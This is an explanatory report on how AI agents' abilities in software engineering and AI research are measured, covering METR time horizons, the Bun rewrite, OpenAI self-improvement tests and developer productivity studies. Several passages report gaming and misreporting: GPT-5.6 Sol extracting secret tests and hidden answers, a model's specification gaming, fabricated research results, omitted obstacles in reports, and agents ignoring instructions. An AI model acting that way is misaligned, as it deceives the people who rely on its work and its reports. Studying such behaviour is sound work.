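A model that fails half the time needs a lot of supervision, so METR also reads the same curve at 80 per cent. Setting P to 0.8 gives:

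log₂ t = log₂ h − (ln 4)/β

If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of five hours and β is 0.6, its 80 per cent horizon is 2.3 halvings shorter, or about one hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, recommends using the 80 per cent figure to decide how much work to give an agent without review, although an agent would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person five hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks near the horizon, so it doesn't have an even chance of success on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on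 the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the code, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who knows a project well would usually finish equivalent work sooner, so a five-hour horizon corresponds to less than five hours of that engineer's work.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. It then found a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR says the correction, made in March, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. Figures from before and after the correction therefore aren't strictly comparable.

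| Model | Release | Estimate | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Before correction | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Before correction | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | Before correction | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Before correction | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Before correction | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | After correction | 4.9 hours |
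| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | After correction | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | After correction | At least 16 hours |

These numbers are much less precise than they look. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about two hours to eight. Its central estimate rose by 55 per cent when METR enlarged its task suite, mostly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs.

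METR's estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles depends heavily on where the data start:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR calculated these doubling times before the correction, which would lengthen them slightly because it lowered the newest models' horizons most. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. With the old suite, it was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024.

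The trend is nevertheless more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratios between models stay the same. The error would affect the trend only if it varied with task length, which might happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

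AI ability may improve unevenly even when the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but climbs steadily after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, the doublings of 2025 represent more progress than many earlier ones.

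The past trend also leaves future growth uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. It also argues that METR's 80 per cent horizons are off by an order of magnitude. These depend much more on the exact shape of the fitted curve than the 50 per cent horizons do, so they deserve less confidence.

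### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so the result for Claude Mythos Preview reflects the limit of the test, and the model's true horizon could be much longer.

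Cheating causes an even larger uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

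| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these three results is a good measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work that would be useless to an employer. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR did not consider any of the results robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research.

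An agent that cheats on a software engineering test by exploiting a flaw in it could also exploit a flaw in how an experiment is scored, and its result would then look like a research success.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's own staff use AI. He finds that agents handle much shorter tasks in that data, and that the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. METR partly agrees. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and Thomas Kwa, a lead author on its original study, wrote for METR that many people overstate how precise the measurements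 are.

METR published a new assessment on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) argues that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

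### Would the people in charge accept the code?

Code that passes its tests can still be bad code. METR asked four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also showed them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have accepted 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted had an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

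Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the reported problem.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after getting comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so later models may well do better. However, METR told the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking new tests, which made the standard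 easier to meet than a real project's.

The study also found weak evidence that acceptance rates are rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. That difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. The gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code is well established for 2025 models, but nobody knows whether it is widening.

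### Half a million lines in 11 days

The largest SWE-bench problems are far smaller than the translation of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires people to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. The language Rust can detect many of these mistakes before the program runs, but Sumner estimated that translating Bun into Rust would take three engineers about a year. In May 2026, agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days.

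*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the process. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write the rules down as a guide for the agents. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448.

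Within two minutes the agents were interfering with one another's work, because they shared one copy of the code and kept running commands that changed all of it. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents between four copies. Up to about 64 agents ran at once. One agent translated each file and two others looked for bugs in the result, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The finished translation didn't compile at first. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, partly while the staff slept. They continued until the whole test suite passed on every supported platform. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

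The project suited agents unusually well. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests, written in a third language, could check either version. The tests contained more than a million checks, and most companies don't have tests this thorough. Gergely adds that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how it will turn out.

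Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that even these tests were not enough. He questions whether tests that missed so many bugs in the original code can be trusted to catch every mistake in a million lines that no person had reviewed. Kelley is not neutral, since Bun was a prominent user of his language, and Sumner is not neutral either.

The evidence partly supports Kelley. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that the translation introduced, all of which his team has fixed. One came from a check that contained a step the program needed. Zig runs this kind of check in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so the feature worked for developers and broke for users. However, Kelley doesn't account for the Rust compiler, which catches many memory errors that tests miss. Its protection is incomplete, because about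 4 per cent of the new code is in sections where Rust allows operations that the compiler can't verify.

The Rust version's performance in use is better evidence than its test results. Anthropic put it into Claude Code, its coding product, in June. The developer Simon Willison confirmed in July that his own copy contained it, and a stable release of Bun followed by late August. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. A serious failure in such widely used software would have been hard to miss, although subtler faults may take longer to appear.

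### What a high score means for AI research

AI companies have plenty of work that resembles the Bun translation. For example, a company that moves its training code to a new kind of chip can run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the results. High coding scores and cases like Bun are good evidence that agents can do much of this work if someone has specified it well.

A new training method has no older version to compare it with. A researcher can use tests to rule out some mistakes in the code, but not to judge whether the idea was worth trying. The time horizon has the same limitation, however long it is. A task that takes a person 200 hours may require keeping track of many details but still have a clear goal and an automatic score.

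Low coding scores would therefore be more informative than high ones. If agents still failed at most one-hour programming tasks, we could safely conclude that they couldn't take over AI research. Success at much longer tasks removes that reason for doubt but doesn't show whether they can choose a research question or recognise a useful answer. METR's November update included one task closer to this kind of work, designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful.

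## What do tests of machine-learning research show?

AI agents now outperform skilled people at some small machine-learning tasks that have a numerical score, such as making a training program run faster. They have done badly at research where they had to choose what to try and judge for themselves whether the answer was good. Tests with a numerical score are far more common because a computer can mark them. Open research has to be marked by an expert who already knows the question well, so there is least evidence about how agents perform on it, although that evidence would be the most useful.

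### Three early benchmarks

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gave agents and human experts the same research tasks and time limits. Each of the seven tasks starts from a simple working solution and has a score to improve. One task is to write a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip. Another is to use small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one.

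With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them an early lead, but they gained much less from extra time. The 32 hours were a total across several attempts, and only the best one counted, so the result doesn't show how either side would do on a single project that lasts for days.

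The agents in that study are now two years out of date. METR has since added the seven environments to the tasks it uses to measure time horizon, but the single overall figure this produces doesn't show whether experts would still outperform agents with 32 hours. In July, METR (2026) proposed a new metric for optimisation tasks like these. The metric could also summarise results on MLE-bench.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. The benchmark compares an agent's score with the scores of the original contestants. At release, the best agent scored well enough to earn a medal in about 17 per cent of the contests.

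The current version has 72 problems, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model. OpenAI kept the most informative contests and replaced the rest with problems from 2025 and 2026. It now scores an agent by ranking its solution among a range of strong solutions produced by a system with extra computing power. An agent at the 80th percentile has beaten 80 per cent of these reference solutions, but the score no longer shows how the agent compares with human contestants.

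PaperBench, a harder test that OpenAI released in 2025, requires agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent at release scored 21 per cent. People with doctoral training in the field scored 41 per cent on three of the papers after 48 hours. PaperBench is not among the five tests that OpenAI now uses to measure self-improvement.

### Speeding up small training runs

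Anthropic gives its models the code that trains a small language model and measures how much faster they can make it run. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, made the code run about 3 times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

The human figure is for a day's work at most, and a specialist with a month might get much further, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is 13 times as good as a person. A speed-up of 52 times is possible only if the original code is very inefficient. Specialists have spent years improving the code that leading companies use for their own training runs, so an agent is very unlikely to make that code 52 times faster. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is better evidence because it shows how quickly the models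 improved.

OpenAI's NanoGPT test has a tougher human comparison, the best solution that anyone has found. The agent gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for AI, and has to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Its score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

score = (original time − agent's time) / original time

A score of 0 per cent means no improvement, and 100 per cent would mean training the model in no time. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which means it trains the model in 27.62 per cent of the original time, or about 3.6 times as fast. The same relative gain in speed adds less to the score when training is already fast. Doubling the original speed adds 50 percentage points, but doubling the speed of the best human solution would add only about 14.

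GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the task doesn't show whether a model could design and run training at the scale of the company's largest models. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls its gain on NanoGPT "a huge jump" and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being little help on a task to being very helpful.

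A similar challenge from the AI company Prime Intellect shows how little room for improvement remains once people have tuned a training run. Agents try to reduce the number of steps that a model with 124 million parameters needs to reach a set accuracy. They start from a well-tuned version that takes 3,290 steps, and they know that a better method exists but have to find it themselves. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps, only about a fifth fewer. The winning improvements mostly change the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters at each step.

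Agents can also raise a score through specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which models had to train a network to label 94 per cent of the pictures in a standard collection correctly, using a single chip and as little training time as possible. According to the post, Claude Fable achieved the best result so far ("sota" is short for "state of the art") but also engaged in specification gaming.

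### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

NanoGPT is one of five tests that OpenAI uses to estimate how much a model could contribute to AI research:

| Test | What the agent has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a fast kernel for OpenAI's own hardware | Speed compared with a baseline, provided the output is correct |
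| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster on one H100 | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours on one H100 | Share closed of the gap to the fully trained version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 prediction problems | Rank among reference solutions |

OpenAI introduced this set with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of its older tests was close to saturation, and another turned out to contain problems impossible to solve under the test conditions.

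The debugging test is probably the closest of the five to daily work in a laboratory. Experienced OpenAI researchers had needed hours or days to solve each bug. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 bugs. The score is imprecise because the test has so few bugs. If they were a random sample of such problems, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 88 per cent.

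OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability. Bugs waste compute and delay experiments, and finding them often requires searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. However, someone debugging a failed experiment already knows that something is wrong, and they may not know this when a bug produces a plausible but false result. Six of the tasks come closer to this harder case, because the agent has to discover bad behaviour in a model or a faulty training environment without any hint about what to look for.

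PostTrainBench Lite covers post-training, the further training that turns a model that has only learned to predict text into one that can do useful tasks. The agent has to find data, choose a method and run the training. OpenAI compares the result with the original model and with a version that has already had post-training:

score = (agent's version − original) / (fully trained version − original)

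If the original model gets 20 per cent on a mathematics test, the fully trained version gets 60 and the agent's version gets 50, the agent scores 30/40, or 0.75. OpenAI caps the score at 1. An agent could score 1 without matching the team that made the fully trained version, because the team needed a model that could do many things, while the agent can concentrate on a single benchmark.

OpenAI has also published a combined self-improvement score. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on this index, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The index covers debugging, kernels, training methods and machine-learning experiments, but OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula. The score therefore can't be read as the percentage of tasks the model passed, or as how close OpenAI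 is to recursive self-improvement. If the index combines scores like those in the table, it adds up bugs solved, time saved and ranks, which have no common unit. The 16-point rise shows that the newer model did better overall, but not how much more research it could do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) applies the same five tests to GPT-6.2 Astra, the first publicly released model that OpenAI rates High for self-improvement. Some scores fell, and Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to look harder at why. He thinks the tests don't give a full picture by themselves but are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally. Relying on that experience is reasonable for OpenAI, but outsiders don't have it and can't check how OpenAI interprets it.

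### Reproducing methods and finding new ones

Research is harder to test when the agent has to work out a procedure for itself. *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks from the company Inherent Laboratories, tests part of this ability. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes how the company removes a figure from a published paper and has an agent recreate it by running the paper's experiments. The tasks come from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026, and the agent works with a slice of one chip. A judge marks the new figure against the original, which the agent can't see, using criteria written for that task.

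These tasks require an agent to fill in details that a paper leaves out, as people constantly do when they build on each other's work. But the paper provides the question, the method and a description of the experiment. The company also uses the tasks to train its own agent, Faraday, so its results need independent confirmation.

In a harder test in October 2026, Epoch AI gave agents a large compute budget to match the gain from a training method they hadn't seen. Even the best reportedly achieved only part of that gain. This kind of test is valuable because it has a clear score but requires the agent to come up with the method. If agents do well at tuning code and badly here, the lack of a clear score can't fully explain the difference.

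Huxiu reports a similar weakness on another benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, where most agents looked for improvements without changing the core learning algorithm. An agent that never changes the algorithm won't discover a better one. Leaving it alone can still be sensible when time is short, because changing a setting is less likely to break the program than changing how the model learns.

There is some evidence of longer chains of improvement. A system called AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improved versions. The gains carried over to tasks it hadn't worked on, and the later versions cheated less. However, nobody has shown that the later versions were better at producing the next improvement, which recursion would require.

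### Open research questions

In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-based team, published the most direct test of open-ended research, which Salvaggio cites as evidence against self-improvement. The team gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agents' answers. The team calls this a "shadow evaluation".

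The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for chips, and web access. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the authors scored one of the resulting papers 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the other 1 out of 6 (a strong rejection). They criticised the design of the experiments and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusions.

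The agents managed the engineering, reading the literature, setting up the chips, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished papers without human help. The team spent over a hundred hours studying the logs, and its own account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), attributes the failure mainly to poor judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the expert reviewers, but quickly rejected them after tests on low-quality or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

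Better feedback probably wouldn't have been enough, because the agents already had a lot of it. They could get reviews of their drafts from AI tools, and these raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, and gave too much weight to the most lenient tool.

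The team acknowledges that two papers are a very small sample, and that the reviewers knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to defend, were mostly negative too. The scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are also much stronger evidence of poor work than a rejection alone would be, since NeurIPS rejects most of the papers that people submit. The team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the problem is less likely to be specific to Claude.

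Anthropic reported a much better result the following month. Its automated alignment researchers, agents that look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend, mitigated all ten failures Anthropic chose for them. This is useful research, and it shows that agents can do more than speed up code. But the agents began with a defined problem, because Anthropic had already decided which failures mattered. The agents in the Princeton study went wrong when they had to turn a broad question into a problem they could solve. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily fix it, since the failure can become rarer without disappearing.

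### Why the results differ

The main reason is that a clear score gives an agent feedback after every attempt. An agent speeding up training code can undo any change that makes it slower. The Princeton agents had no equivalent way to tell whether a week spent on a hypothesis would be worthwhile.

This dependence on a score also encourages gaming. Huxiu recounts an early example from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and revise its own problem-solving rules. The program rated rules by how much they contributed to discoveries. One rule earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors whenever another rule found something. Any score for research needs protection from this sort of trick, and a measurement of speed is easier to protect than a judgement about whether an idea is important.

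A reliable score also makes it possible to pick the best of several attempts. If each of ten independent attempts has a one in five chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A laboratory that can check results easily can benefit in the same way, so counting the best attempt is not inherently misleading. But some of the apparent gain may be luck. If ten versions of a program are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Measuring that version again would correct this. When the output is a research paper with no reliable score, someone has to read all ten to find the best.

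Readers also have to rely on what agents write about their own work. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. In the Princeton study, one reviewer complained that the writing was so dense and full of hedges that it obscured what the agent had done. These problems matter a great deal when the write-up is the main evidence, but not much when a computer times the finished code. People also overstate results by choosing which ones to publish. METR warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

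Memory probably explains less of the difference. Agents may have learned the winning methods for public contests from their training data, just as models had learned some of the fixes in SWE-bench. An agent could also remember a figure from a famous paper. But GPT-6 Astra solved most of the bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments, whose solutions weren't on the web. Unless OpenAI had trained the model on those solutions, the model must have worked them out. Agents can therefore do well on unfamiliar problems when the goal is clear. Memory is still a serious concern for any test of whether an agent can invent a method, because an agent that recalls a little-known paper can appear to have had a new idea.

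The tests also have much smaller computing budgets than a laboratory does. PostTrainBench Lite allows five hours on one chip. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an open contest that drew more than 2,000 entries, in which each training run could last up to ten minutes on eight chips. Trials this short let an agent make up for poor judgment about what to try by making many attempts, so success in these tests may not carry over to a company's most expensive experiments.

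The Princeton agents arguably had too little money. Their $3,000 had to last six days, whereas the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. A bigger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its allowance in about two days, according to R&D World. The Claude agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235, and one of them declared its project complete with seven hours left, so more money probably wouldn't have helped them.

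## How much does AI speed up engineers and researchers at work?

Uplift is how much a person or team gets done with AI divided by how much they would get done without it. In the most detailed company study, uplift for software engineers was about 1.5 in April 2026, if the number of code changes they make is a fair measure of what they get done. People often estimate their own uplift at between two and four, while the amount of finished software seems to have grown by a factor of less than 1.5. Nobody outside the AI companies has measured uplift for the researchers who build the leading models, so the figures for them come from the companies or from calculations based on company data.

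### METR's randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) covers models from February to June 2025. Those models could do far less on their own than today's agents, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of staff estimates.

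METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers, which would make them 1.22 times as fast. The confidence interval runs from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimated cut is 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

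METR believes the true gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two with it.

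A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52 per cent. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial measures a saving of only 10 per cent.

This problem may also have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

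The second trial had other faults. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups from 5 to 25 per cent, depending on which tasks and developers get more weight. It uses values chosen to favour high speed-ups, but reweighting cannot account for tasks that developers never submitted.

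In its progress report for that winter, METR still judged that newer models were causing "material acceleration", and that this kind of trial had become unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or trials with the same fixed tasks for everyone. METR's *Notes* also lists a study of 5,305 records of its own staff working with Claude Code, but that method gives only an upper bound on the gain.

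### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can avoid this recruitment problem by comparing developers' output before and after they start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been added to the project. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

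The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase, so the team compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026.

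Even that figure depends on the method, because the developers decided for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, and average over all the months since adoption. They give 1.14 and 1.18, neither of which is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think both are too low, because these methods attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to a general trend rather than to AI.

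Developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer rose faster than the total. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

AI adoption also raised output much more in newer code, by 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable setting, so their results are closer to an upper bound for ordinary firms. The results may not be an upper bound for an AI company such as Anthropic, which has little old code because it was founded in 2021, and whose staff get new models before anyone else.

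At the company in the study, the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss many subtler faults.

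*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, cites more worrying data on quality from Faros AI, an engineering analytics company, covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

Open-source AI projects give a rare public view of how people review code for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17 per cent of recent pull requests, a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without traces of AI. The typical rate for those with traces was about 8 points lower, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Review fell below 30 per cent for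 contributors who run fleets of agents. The decline therefore seems concentrated among the people who have automated the most.

### From code written to software shipped

Pull requests are only a step towards software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched those who used AI with similar developers who didn't use AI. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent.

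The gain shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. The figures for projects and releases come from a summary by MIT Sloan, and those for lines and pull requests from LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026):

| What the developers produced | Increase with AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741 per cent | 8.4 |
| Commits | 180 per cent | 2.8 |
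| Pull requests | 65 per cent | 1.65 |
| Projects | 50 per cent | 1.5 |
| Releases | 30 per cent | 1.3 |

LeadDev reports only a 20 per cent increase in releases, so the last row is uncertain, but the pattern is the same with either figure.

Some of the decline reflects how developers work, since an agent may save its edits more often than a person would or use more lines to do the same thing. The rest comes from work that AI has sped up less, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it, and getting it to work with everything else. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At 1, a given percentage increase in either input always has the same percentage effect on output. Below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits output.

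An elasticity this low severely limits the gain. Suppose AI effort (a) and human effort (h) matter equally at the start, and both begin at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for output is:

output = (½ a⁻³ + ½ h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If h stays at 1, output rises to 1.24 when a rises to 2.8, and to only 1.26 even if a becomes infinite. Better coding tools would then add almost nothing until people did more of the remaining work or AI took over some of it. But the estimate describes recent tools, and it should rise if agents learn to review and test software well.

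Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four major app marketplaces but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps however many there are, which weakens this as evidence against AI's usefulness. But it does show that writing more software doesn't necessarily produce more value. In AI research, the equivalent of a released product is an improvement that makes it into the next model, and no company publishes a count of those.

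### What AI companies measure about themselves

Companies most often report the share of their code that AI writes, but they define it differently. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have also put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that are never merged. The 80 per cent figure is conservative because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

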